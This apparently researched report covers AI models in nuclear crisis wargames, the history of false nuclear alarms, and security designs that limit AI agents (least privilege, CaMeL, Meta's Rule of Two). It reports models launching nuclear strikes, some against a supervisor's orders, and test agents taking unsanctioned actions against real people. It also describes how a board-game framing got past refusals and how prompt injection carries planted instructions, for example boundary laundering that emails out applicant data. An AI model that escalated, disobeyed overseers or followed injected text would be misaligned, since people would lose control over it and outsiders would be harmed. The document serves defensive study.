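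Sonnet's explanations in Japanese often mentioned civilian deaths or moral duty. Even in English, it launched in one of the 13 runs in which its reasoning contained moral words, and in 11 of the 17 in which it didn't. Touchent suggests that Japanese texts about the atomic bombings shaped these associations. That is plausible but untested, and the word "Hiroshima" appeared only once in 8,646 explanations.

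### From a game to a real crisis

GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments. It recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers on the benchmark's escalation scenarios, and it launched in at least 93 per cent of Touchent's runs. In Payne's games its behaviour depended on the deadline. The studies differed in many ways, including the prompts and the model's settings, so we cannot tell from them why the results differed. But the results vary far too much for any one figure to represent GPT-5.2's general tendency to use nuclear weapons.

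The rules of the games probably explain much of it. Payne's rules gave territory to whoever chose the higher rung, so a concession nearly always lost territory, and a side could win by destroying the other's cities. Under Touchent's rules, a launch carried no penalty and was certain to win. The benchmark has no score and no winner, and the models tested on it almost never chose nuclear use. Launching missiles in a board game does not show what a person would do as president, and the same may be true of a model. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, likewise finds that the King's College results offer limited insight into real escalation. It describes a different approach that uses concrete scenarios, such as a conflict over Taiwan in 2030, and draws on exercises with human players.

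But a military adviser also works towards a goal set by somebody else. An officer ordered to hold a province knows without being told that saving cities matters more. Touchent's prompt leaves out such considerations, so it tests whether a model will take them into account anyway. Claude often did so in Japanese. GPT-5.2 launched in one case, noting in its explanation that the game attached no penalty to doing so. Any adviser with incomplete instructions would be dangerous if it habitually reasoned this way.

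Touchent presented the task as a board game because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused when he asked them directly about a nuclear strike. His launch rates therefore don't measure how often a model would refuse a direct request. But this simple change was enough to get around the refusals, and military planners have legitimate reasons to present such questions as games.

A fixed menu of options is another artificial feature. To test its effect, Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of their prompts with "None of the above" added. The models chose it in 19 per cent of escalation answers and 39 per cent of the others. Most of the alternatives they proposed were close to an existing option with conditions attached, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. The menu therefore leaves out some useful detail, but it probably does not cause the escalation. In Payne's games, the models ignored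 eight peaceful options, so a lack of such options clearly wasn't what kept them from backing down.

Payne's character descriptions may have had more influence. He described one of the leaders as unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures, and Gemini then wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was "a tool, not just a trait". Some of what looks like a model's personality may come from the role it was assigned. Payne counters that each model played both leaders and kept its distinctive style in both roles.

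Developers have since replaced the models in all three studies with newer ones, which might behave better or worse. Past progress gives little reason to expect automatic improvement. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 models newer than those Rivera's group used. Better reasoning did not remove the dangerous behaviour, and some models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. These findings are a reason to repeat the tests with each new model, but they do not show how the newest ones would behave.

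A more basic difference is that models make the decisions in these games, whereas a military headquarters would most likely use them for advice. Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. A human can reject a bad recommendation, given enough time and information to check it. RUSI expects AI to affect nuclear strategy mainly through how it helps people think about escalation.

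Advice can do harm more gradually than a launch order. If briefing after briefing lists a nuclear threat among the options, officials may come to see it as an ordinary step. Jensen and colleagues worry about this because the models in their benchmark suggested making threats much more readily than carrying them out. None of these experiments measured whether such advice changes what people decide.

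### Inconsistency as a reason for caution

The sensitivity to wording weakens both predictions about what a model would do in a real crisis and the case for connecting one to a command system. Anyone proposing such a connection has to show that the model behaves acceptably in situations nobody can list in advance, and a good result in one language, with one phrasing, on one run is poor evidence of that. Jensen and colleagues conclude that answers which change on repetition "are not a sound basis for high-stakes decisions".

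One possible remedy is to ask the model several times and take the majority answer. If it recommends a nuclear threat in 20 per cent of runs, a majority of five independent runs will do so only about 6 per cent of the time. But if it does so in 60 per cent of runs, the majority will recommend the threat about 68 per cent of the time, because voting makes the model's more common answer even more common. Voting would not help with Claude Sonnet in the tied game, where most runs in English favoured launching and most runs in Japanese favoured holding back. Showing the commander all five answers would at least reveal any disagreement, though this would help only if there was time to consider it.

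A model's advice could be consistent and still be terrible. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers in the benchmark's escalation scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often.

Human advisers are inconsistent too, but the benchmark has no human answers to compare with the models'. Jensen and colleagues left them out because experts can disagree starkly, so a fair comparison would need a large and varied group. Such a study might find that experts give inconsistent answers as often as the models do. Even then, a group of human advisers would be less likely than copies of one model to all make the same mistake.

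## AI connected to nuclear warning and command

In the crisis games, a language model picked a nuclear option from a menu. A real launch order comes at the end of a long chain of sensors, computers and people. A state is more likely to add AI near the start of that chain, where officers work out whether a signal means an attack.

### From a sensor to a launch order

The most detailed public description of the American warning system is *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators who investigated a series of false alarms. It divides the system into sensors, computer centres and command posts. Satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor soon after launch, and ground radars detect the missile itself some minutes later. Because the two types of sensor measure different things, a natural event that triggers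 a false alarm in one is unlikely to trigger one in the other.

In 1980 the data went to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command in Colorado. NORAD's computers analysed it and sent the results to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, and to the Pentagon and a backup site in Maryland. The satellites and the newest radar for detecting submarine-launched missiles also sent data directly to all four command posts.

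Officers discussed doubtful signals in up to three stages. The first, a missile display conference, brought together the duty officers. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference added senior figures such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The third, a missile attack conference, would bring in the president. In the 18 months to June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147 about signals that might have meant a threat to North America. Hart and Goldwater count four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980. Nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference.

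Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. Officers confirm the president's identity with a code, then send the decision as a short coded order, which launch crews check against their own codes.

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one fired from a nearby submarine can take much less. A country that wants to fire its land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them has to detect the attack, decide and launch within that time. This option, called *launch on warning*, entered American war plans under presidents Carter and Reagan, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a research institute that publishes declassified documents. One of those documents, a 1975 RAND report, estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision.

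### Always and never

Nuclear command systems have to meet two requirements, which specialists call "always" and "never". An authorised order must always reach the weapons, and the weapons must work, even if an attack has destroyed much of the network. The weapons must never launch or explode without an authorised order.

Measures that make valid launch orders more likely to be carried out often make invalid ones more likely to succeed, and measures that block invalid orders often block valid ones too. Suppose, as an invented example, that each launch officer fails to carry out a valid order 2 per cent of the time and wrongly acts on an invalid one once in 1,000 times, and that the officers make mistakes independently. If either of two officers could launch alone, a valid order would fail only once in 2,500 times, but an invalid one would succeed about twice in 1,000. If both had to act together,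 an invalid order would succeed once in a million times, but a valid one would fail about 4 per cent of the time. Designers can recover some of the reliability lost by requiring two officers if they let several crews launch the same missiles.

The Soviet system Perimeter, developed in the 1980s, prioritised ensuring that retaliation would be possible. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) explains that Soviet leaders feared an American strike would kill them before they could order retaliation. Under set conditions, such as nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that broadcast launch orders to the missiles. Perimeter moved much of the decision from national leaders to automatic indicators, without needing AI.

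### The false alarm of 9 November 1979

NORAD used to test new software on the same computers that handled live warnings. On the morning of 9 November 1979, data from a simulated Soviet attack got into the operational system. The screens showed 1,400 approaching missiles, according to the National Security Archive.

Officers convened a threat assessment conference. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that Minuteman launch crews received a preliminary warning and at least ten fighters took off. The president's airborne command post took off without the president aboard. Officers then examined the raw satellite data and checked with the radar sites, which had detected nothing. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, says that leaders decided after six minutes not to retaliate.

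According to the Archive, software simulating an attack to test the computers had somehow sent its data to the regular warning display. The Archive calls press reports that someone had loaded the wrong tape a distortion. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote after four months of investigation that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both.

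The clearest historical example of a wrong connection in a nuclear system involved test software at NORAD. The software had no authority over any weapon, but it could send data to the displays, and the other command posts acted on the information they received from NORAD.

NORAD afterwards built a separate test centre for $16 million so that it would no longer run tests on the live computers, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). Before the centre opened, exercise data caused another mix-up. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980) describes a simulation on 5 March 1980 at a radar site not yet in service. The system matched a simulated target to a real one, and NORAD convened a display conference.

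The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Journalists later asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and respond in kind, starting a cycle of escalation. An official said only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

### The faulty chip and the sunlit clouds

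At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose staff saw no missiles. SAC still ordered its bomber crews to start their engines, because aircraft on the ground would have only minutes to escape. The display cleared, then showed intercontinental missiles. Later, the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

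Officers concluded within minutes that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical sequence, and the attack data differed between command posts.

The false alarm came from messages that NORAD sent constantly to check its lines to the other posts. These messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would appear, and a faulty 46-cent chip changed some zeros to twos. NORAD's staff had no display of their outgoing messages. They ran the equipment again to find the error, and on 6 June it produced another false warning of an attack. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) reports that a program change meant to recognise the error did not do so immediately. NORAD then changed the format of its line checks and added a display of outgoing warnings. SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data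 with the direct sensor reports under most conditions.

In a well-known story, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was about to wake the president with news of 2,200 Soviet missiles when he learned in a final call that other warning systems had detected no launches. This probably happened on the night of 3 June 1980. The Archive's 2012 account dates the 3 a.m. call to November 1979, but that month's alarm came shortly before 9 a.m. Kimball (2019) gives the June date, which is consistent with a call at night. The number 2,200 would also fit the June alarm, in which a faulty chip replaced zeros with twos.

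On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system falsely reported several missile launches from the United States. The satellites watched the edge of the Earth, where a rising missile would stand out against black space and reflected sunlight would usually be weak. That night the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields lined up so that high clouds reflected an unusual amount of sunlight towards the satellite.

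Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, later told journalists that he had refused to pass on the alarm because nobody starts a war with only five missiles. He had been told to expect a massive strike. Forden bases his account of Petrov's reasoning on those interviews. He warns that the result might have been different if the satellites had reported hundreds of launches. The Soviet Union apparently responded to the false alarm by adding satellites that viewed the missile fields from a second angle.

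Petrov's reasoning would not have helped in 1979, when the false attack was a realistic simulation of a massive strike. Officers recognized that error only because they could check sensors the simulation had not affected.

Hart and Goldwater said the United States was not close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people evaluated the data at every step. But Scott Sagan argued that the same errors could have been much more dangerous during a political crisis, or if Soviet missile tests had happened at the same time.

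### What a second warning adds

An alarm from a very good sensor can still be weak evidence of an attack if attacks are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack at any given check is one in a million, and that the sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in one of every 10,000 checks without an attack. A million checks would then produce about one real alarm and 100 false ones, so the chance that any given alarm was real would be only about 1 per cent.

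The odds of an attack start at about one to a million. An alarm is 9,900 times as likely during an attack as without one (0.99/0.0001), so it raises the odds to about 0.0099. If a second, independent sensor of the same quality also gives an alarm, the odds rise by the same factor to about 98 to one, or a 99 per cent chance of attack.

If the second report is an AI summary that merely repeats the first sensor's report, it would be the same whether the alarm was true or false, so the chance of attack stays at 1 per cent. Even a slight dependence between two real sensors matters. If a shared fault triggers the second sensor in one of every 100 false alarms from the first, the chance of attack after two alarms is about 49 per cent.

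| Evidence | Chance of attack |
|---|---|
| One alarm, and a second independent sensor detects nothing | About 0.01% |
| One alarm | 1% |
| One alarm and an AI summary of it | 1% |
| Two alarms from sensors with the shared fault | 49% |
| Two alarms from independent sensors | 99% |

Several reports from one source can look like independent confirmation if readers cannot see where the reports came from. Wright (2015) points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that in 1979 the same false attack appeared at four command centres, so it did not look like a local glitch. All four displays were repeating one error. An AI briefing could mislead readers in the same way if it listed a satellite alert, a NORAD report and an increase in military messages without showing that the alert had caused the other two.

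AI can make reports from otherwise independent sensors depend on one another. If the software treats faint radar echoes as more suspicious after a satellite alarm, the radar report is no longer a separate check on that alarm. A briefing would therefore need to show the original source of each item and what the radar would have reported without the satellite alarm.

The effect of an alarm also depends on how likely leaders already thought an attack was. If leaders in a crisis put the chance at one in 1,000 instead of one in a million, a single alarm raises it to about 91 per cent. This supports Sagan's point about crises, since people who already expect an attack could find a false alarm from the same faulty chip far more convincing.

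*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin 2025, Texas National Security Review) argues that an AI system combining all the warning data would almost certainly have taken the 1979 alarm for a real attack. Lin assumes that the exercise supplied all the sensor readings expected in an attack. But the officers found no attack in the raw data. An AI system working only from NORAD's processed data would have made the same mistake, but one with its own connection to the sensors might have detected the contradiction.

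Better software could also reduce false alarms. In the example, cutting them to one in 100,000 checks would raise the chance that a single alarm signals a real attack from 1 to 9 per cent. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software in 2024 to eliminate false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has also announced plans for technology that combines satellite, radar and intelligence data. The Northrop Grumman software seems easier to test, because engineers have recordings of many real missile launches. They have none of a nuclear missile attack, so a system that judges whether a launch is part of one must learn largely from simulations. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024) warns that such a system might learn patterns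 that exist only in the simulations, and that an adversary could tamper with its training data.

### Routes that avoid launch control

Lin writes that nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer decide on a nuclear launch. But AI is entering the work around that decision. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) reports that the commander of American nuclear forces said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to his command's mission of interpreting large amounts of data. The public does not know how any country uses AI for particular tasks in nuclear command.

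Intelligence summaries influence how likely leaders think an attack is before any alarm. If an AI tool wrongly describes a military exercise as preparation for war, leaders will find a later false alarm more convincing.

AI tools used to plan conventional attacks can create a risk of nuclear escalation. A tool might recommend bombing a headquarters without accounting for the enemy's use of it to control nuclear forces. The enemy could then mistake a limited attack for an attempt to disarm it. Planners normally look for this risk, but the Arms Control Association worries that AI tools with poor data could lead them to underestimate it.

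An AI agent defending a network against an intruder could disconnect a part that also carries warning data. If officers lose that data during a crisis, they may suspect that an attack has begun. Some systems have treated lost communication as part of the grounds for launching. Perimeter's conditions for retaliation, for example, included lost contact with leaders.

In Lin's example, an AI system has authority to attack satellites that guide an enemy's conventional weapons, but the enemy also needs those satellites for its nuclear forces. The attack could look like the first step of a nuclear war, even though the AI has no connection to the attacker's nuclear command. Drones could also threaten mobile missile launchers, as the Arms Control Association notes, and the launchers' owner might respond by putting more warheads on missiles it plans to launch on warning.

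### Criteria for lower-risk uses

Lin proposes six conditions that make a use of AI in the nuclear field less risky. He gives predictive maintenance, which forecasts when parts will fail, as a low-stakes use. It compares with real-time analysis of warning data as follows:

| Condition | Predictive maintenance | Deciding whether a warning is real |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes have minor consequences | Usually | No |
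| Businesses use something similar | Yes, for aircraft and machinery | Only for parts of the task |
| People have time to review the output | Days or weeks | Minutes |
| People can check the output against known facts | Yes, by inspecting the part | Hardly, before any missile lands |
| The rest of the system works without the AI | Yes, with a fixed replacement schedule | Only if officers keep the raw data and the skill to read it |
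| People can limit the damage if it fails | Yes, with spare parts and other missiles | Before a launch, but hardly after one |

Lin says that the conditions cannot be measured on a common scale, and that a use is more likely to make sense the more of them it meets. Counting them could mislead, however, because a use might meet five conditions and still be unacceptable if a mistake could start a nuclear war. The conditions are more useful for showing which safeguards a proposal lacks.

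He also sees uses that could strengthen human control. Software could continuously scan records on people with access to nuclear weapons and refer signs of unreliability to a human reviewer. It could also recognise authorised staff by the way they walk, but a gait detector that mistakenly locked out a launch crew during an attack would violate the "always" requirement.

### Isolation, one-way links and two-person authorisation

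The Arms Control Association recommends separating early-warning systems from the systems that authorise the use of nuclear weapons. A person would have to carry information from one to the other, which would create a "firebreak" against several kinds of accident. Hart and Goldwater similarly advised in 1980 that the people who judge whether an attack is under way should remain separate from those who respond to it.

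A one-way gateway like those in industrial plants could enforce part of this separation by giving an AI system only copies of the live sensor data. If NORAD had run its tests behind such a gateway, the simulated attack could not have reached the live displays. But warnings still have to reach the command posts, and a gateway would not filter out false ones. The posts therefore also need sensor data that has not gone through the AI, and their computers should reject anything in the format used for exercises.

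*Two-person authorisation* means that nobody can carry out a critical step alone. In a Minuteman control centre, for example, two officers have to turn their keys together. This protects against a rogue officer, and would also help against an AI agent that had stolen one officer's credentials. It does not protect against a genuine order based on a false warning, because the officers check the order and not the reasons for it. The president can order a launch without a second person's consent. Requiring two people to confirm a warning would help only if they had separate evidence.

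Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) suggests that states discuss automated firebreaks, which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. Somebody would have to define those actions in advance, which the satellite example shows is hard. A firebreak triggered by mistake could also stop a legitimate response, so armed forces would probably demand a way to override it.

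### The dispute over a human in the loop

Several nuclear-armed states have promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Those who favour relying on people can point to the alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, all of which people recognised as false. Defense Secretary Harold Brown warned President Carter to expect more false alerts but said that "human safeguards" left no chance of an irreversible response.

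Lin considers a human in the loop necessary but doubts that this requirement is enough. He imagines a fully automated chain that processes the sensor data and gives the national leader a high-confidence recommendation. The leader still decides, but has no other information to go on, and automation bias makes the recommendation harder to reject. Lin prefers terms such as "meaningful human control", which at least raise the question of what the human is supposed to do. He also notes that it is unclear whether "the loop" includes assessing warnings or only deciding to launch.

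The historical cases support Lin's position more than they support relying on a promise of human approval alone. In 1979 and 1980 the officers could consult sensors directly, and Petrov knew enough about nuclear strategy to find a five-missile attack implausible. A leader who sees only an AI summary has neither advantage. However, the cases are few, and none occurred during a crisis as severe as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They also provide little evidence about the opposite mistake, in which people dismiss a real attack. Hart and Goldwater could not determine whether the controllers of June 1980 could have handled a real attack that began amid false data.

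Human control also requires time. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, warns that AI could speed up a crisis until leaders feel compelled to authorise a response before they understand what is happening. Faster analysis could also give leaders more time to think, if they do not use the minutes saved to act sooner. A country that did not plan to launch on warning could wait to see whether any warheads arrived. Lin points out that retiring missiles in fixed silos would remove the need to launch them before an attack destroys them, though he takes no position on whether the United States should retire its own. Supporters of silo missiles argue that an enemy would have to use hundreds of warheads to destroy them, which helps deter an attack.

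## Technical limits on what a connected component can do

Computer security has a counterpart to the rule that two Minuteman officers must turn their keys together. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists it among eight principles for designing shared computers. Four of the eight are especially useful for AI components because they limit what a component can do, whether the problem comes from an attacker, a careless installer or the model itself.

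### Four principles from 1975

The principle of *least privilege* limits a component to the authority its task requires. For example, an assistant that reports sales figures would use a database account that can only read the sales table. If the model requests a deletion, whatever the reason, the database rejects the request.

Software with *safe defaults* permits only actions that someone has expressly allowed. A list of forbidden actions works badly with an agent because the agent may try things its developers never thought to forbid. With a safe default, the package service through which OpenAI's agents reached the internet would have fetched only approved packages.

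*Complete mediation* means checking every access. Checking an agent's login gives little protection once the agent has read a stranger's message. Each check also has to consider whom the component is acting for, which the operating system in Norm Hardy's story failed to do.

*Separation of privilege* means that two parties must agree to an important action. *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems*, a set of lecture slides, illustrates it with a missile launch. An AI component might propose a payment that a person or a separate program has to approve. Two copies of one model that read the same text don't work well as the two parties, because the same injected sentence can compromise both.

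Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, wrote that two of these principles, least privilege and separation of privilege, had become staples of security practice, while a third, complete mediation, had "failed to thrive". Neglecting complete mediation is riskier with agents, since their behaviour can change in the middle of a task.

Telling a model what it may not do cannot replace any of the four. Wibowo and Polyzos (2026), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, point out that a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. In a long session, the software may cut the oldest text, including the safety instructions, and an attacker can cause this by filling the conversation with harmless chatter. Developers can keep the instructions in place or repeat them, but the model may still follow injected text. *CapLite* (2026) reports tests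 with a small language model in which 969 of 7,432 attacks (13 per cent) succeeded even though the software repeated the prompt.

### Credentials, approvals, records and shutdown

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026) turns these principles into practical advice. It warns against shared and long-lived credentials, a month after OpenAI's agents had used a shared credential on their way to Hugging Face. It recommends that each task start with a digital token that records who requested the work, which agent is doing it and for what purpose. Other software exchanges this token for a *short-lived credential* that works for one resource and one kind of action. The credential stays out of the text that the model reads, so the model cannot repeat it in a message or save it for later. Someone who steals a credential that expires after ten minutes can use it for ten minutes at most.

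Reading and writing need separate permissions, even when both go through the same connection to a service. Searching a company's support tickets, for example, carries a different risk from changing them. Reading can also do lasting harm, because a medical record can't be made private again once a stranger has seen it.

Approval makes most sense for steps that are hard to undo. OpenAI suggests working out an agent's *maximum completed effect*, the most consequential result it can produce before somebody else has to make a decision. If an agent drafts letters to customers but a person sends them, this effect is small. The approver should see the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. A request only for permission to "use the mail service" gives the approver no basis for a decision. The experiments on automation bias show that even a good display does not guarantee careful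 review.

Logs should link the person who requested a task to the agent, each tool call, any approval and the result. The agent must not be able to edit them. Logs don't prevent problems by themselves, but they can help people notice them sooner. A *rate limit* caps how many actions a component can take, or how much it can change, in a given period. This gives people time to react, and it would have helped at Knight Capital, where software sent millions of unwanted orders in 45 minutes.

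Shutting down an agent requires both stopping its work and revoking its credentials. Another service that holds a valid credential can carry on after staff stop the program, and work already under way may continue if they only revoke the credential. If the agent controls machinery, staff also have to decide what state to leave the machinery in. Stopping an agent that has just lowered a pump's pressure leaves the pressure low, so the shutdown procedure should restore the last setting that a person approved.

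### How CaMeL keeps outside text from choosing actions

Narrow credentials reduce the harm from a prompt injection, but the injected text can still cause the component to misuse whatever authority it has left. Used alone, filters that look for suspicious instructions have failed under determined testing. Even in the small experiment in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), 7.5 per cent of attacks succeeded against each of two filters.

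CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, assumes that a model will sometimes obey injected text. It therefore uses two models and gives no tools to the one that reads outside text. The idea of using two models comes from the programmer Simon Willison. CaMeL adds to this a way to track where each piece of data came from, which *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes.

Suppose a supervisor at the water utility asks, "Find out which pump the supplier's latest notice is about, and write a work order to inspect it." CaMeL would handle the request in five steps:

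1. A planning model receives the supervisor's request and a description of the available tools, but no mail. It writes a short program that fetches the notice, extracts the pump number and creates a work order for that pump.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It begins by fetching the notice.
3. A second model, the quarantined model, reads the notice and returns the pump number. It has no tools.
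4. The interpreter stores the number with labels that record its origin and what the program may do with it. Anything the program calculates from the number carries those labels too.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with the utility's security policies. A policy might allow a number from an outside message in a work order, but never in a pump setting.

The notice might also contain an instruction to lower the pressure. The planning model never receives that instruction, and the program has no step that changes a pressure. The instruction may mislead the quarantined model, but that model can only return a wrong pump number, which might lead the technicians to inspect the wrong pump.

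CaMeL prevents outside text from adding steps to the plan, but the text can still affect the steps already in it, so the protection depends on what the supervisor asked for. If she had told the assistant to apply whatever setting the notice recommended, the program would have included a pressure change, and the sender would have chosen the number unless a policy forbade it. Outside text can also influence which branch a program takes. If the program orders an urgent inspection whenever a notice is marked urgent, the sender can trigger an inspection by marking the notice that way.

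### Test results and the cost in completed tasks

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL on systems in which one agent delegates work to others. They ran 949 attack cases with each of five models. On average, 12.9 per cent of the attacks succeeded without CaMeL, compared with 0.2 per cent when every agent used it.

Success rates varied widely around the average. Without protection, attacks succeeded 36.1 per cent of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5 per cent against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. CaMeL therefore had few attacks left to prevent with the strongest models. Those models are not necessarily safe, because the benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, while a real attacker can keep adjusting the text until an attack works. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that in large tests, such adaptive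 attacks have succeeded at least sometimes against every frontier model evaluated.

In tests on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark for operating and maintaining industrial equipment, CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The tests ran CaMeL without security policies, so they measure the effect of separating plan from data but not the effect of the checks in the fifth step. A strict policy could block more tasks.

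Many of the drawbacks arise because the planning model has to write its program before it sees any results, so it must know in advance what form each tool's output will take. Some tasks do not fit this approach at all. For example, the model cannot write a fixed plan for "Do what the engineer asks in her last message" until the message has been read. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 41 defences and found that most cannot support tasks that depend on such context, and that 33 of the 41 require extra computation. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences based on prompts or filters.

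The experiment in *The Devil is in the Context* allows a direct comparison with filters:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 2.5% | 27.5% |
| DeBERTa (filter) | 7.5% | 40% |
| PromptArmor (filter) | 7.5% | 90% |

Without any defence, 17.5 per cent of the attacks succeeded. All these percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests there were only about 40 cases, so the difference between 2.5 and 7.5 per cent may be just two attacks. The difference in completed tasks is much larger. On these figures, PromptArmor would be the sensible choice for an assistant that manages a calendar, but a utility might well accept fewer completed tasks from one that can open valves, since a person can do the rest.

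### Chains of agents and newer designs

CaMeL's protection can fail when protected agents pass work to one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with one agent that read a database, another that sent notifications and a third that coordinated them. A user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, a messaging service, but the database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address.

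The database agent and the coordinator both treated the planted text as data, as CaMeL requires. The coordinator then put the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The notification agent's planning model read the planted instruction and added the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*, because untrusted text becomes trusted as it passes from one agent to the next. Every attack that still succeeded against CaMeL in their main test worked this way.

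Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output, so the notification agent can forward the summary without its planning model reading it. No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL in the 949 cases for each model. On AssetOpsBench, it lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points on average, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

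*CapLite* compares several other designs that limit tool calls without copying CaMeL's structure. Progent derives a policy from the user's request, checks it before each tool call and updates it after each successful one. IPIGuard works out in advance which calls depend on which others, then follows that plan. DRIFT combines assigned privileges with a component that isolates injected instructions. CapLite is for small models, which may write poor security rules, so it does not have the model write any. *CaMeLoT* extends CaMeL with temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. This could help enforce rules such as "never send mail after opening a personnel file", whose violations are easy to miss when each action is checked separately.

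### Meta's Rule of Two

A small company is unlikely to install a custom interpreter, but it can still avoid the worst combinations of access. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a short test for this. An agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes input from sources that nobody has reason to trust.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
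- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An assistant that reads incoming mail, searches the user's mailbox and sends replies has all three properties, so a spam message could make it collect private letters and forward them to the attacker. Developers can prevent this by letting the assistant read only mail from trusted senders, keeping it away from private data, or having a person check its replies before they are sent. If a task needs all three properties, Meta calls for a person to approve the agent's actions or for some other reliable check.

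An agent can sometimes switch between permitted pairs within a session. In Meta's example, an agent browses the web without access to private data, then loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The switch must be one-way, because an agent that regained the ability to communicate could send out what it had read.

The Rule of Two covers the most serious results of prompt injection, and Meta says it supplements least privilege rather than replacing it. An agent with only properties B and C satisfies the rule but can still misread a manual and set the wrong pressure. An agent with only A and C also satisfies it, and can harm outsiders without access to private data. AISI's test agents used open internet access to take unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Removing sensitive data from the agents' environment would have done more to protect AISI than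 to protect anyone else.

### Apollo Research's questions before a connection

The Rule of Two treats a holiday-booking assistant and a pump controller much alike. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, starts instead with where the system will be used. Its framework is meant to prevent people from losing control of advanced AI. Because researchers disagree about which abilities would make a model dangerous in this way, and at what level, the framework concentrates on three things that people can decide before they connect a model.

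A model's *deployment context* is the combination of its environment and its job. A model that transcribes old documents for an army is in a military environment, but its job carries much less risk than selecting targets. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction could have severe consequences and could spread because of features such as complexity and little time to respond. They cite Perrow for the second condition.

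*Affordances* are the resources and opportunities a system's environment provides for affecting the world, such as an internet connection or a way to run code. *Permissions* determine which possible actions the system is authorised to take. For example, a model might be able to reach a social media site but have permission only to read posts there, not to publish them. The table applies the framework's main questions to the water utility's original assistant.

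| Subject | Questions | Answers for the original assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | Is it high-stakes? Could a failure spread to other systems? | Yes, because it can affect the water supply. Low pressure could also hinder firefighters and hospitals. |
| Affordances | Does the task need each one? What is everything it makes possible? | Writing work orders needs no pump access. The supervisor's login gives access to every pump. |
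| Permissions | Are they the minimum? Do the benefits justify less human oversight? | No. The night shift saves some driving, but a stranger's message can change the pressure. |

Stix and colleagues also ask whether a future, more capable system might persuade poorly informed users to give it more affordances or permissions. They want the assessment repeated at set intervals and whenever the risks change. They would reject deployment for a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, regardless of the benefits and safeguards.

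These questions require judgement, and the framework has no score that separates acceptable connections from unacceptable ones. It is useful partly because of the order in which it asks the questions. The utility's installer started with the login that was available and never had to explain why a maintenance assistant needed access to every pump.

### The water utility's permissions, redesigned

The utility can still give the night shift the small remote adjustments it wanted, by replacing the single assistant with four parts:

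| Part | What it can read | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Mail reader, a model | Supplier mail and attachments | Fill in a form for the technicians |
| Order writer, a model | Approved manuals and staff fault reports | Draft work orders for a technician to approve |
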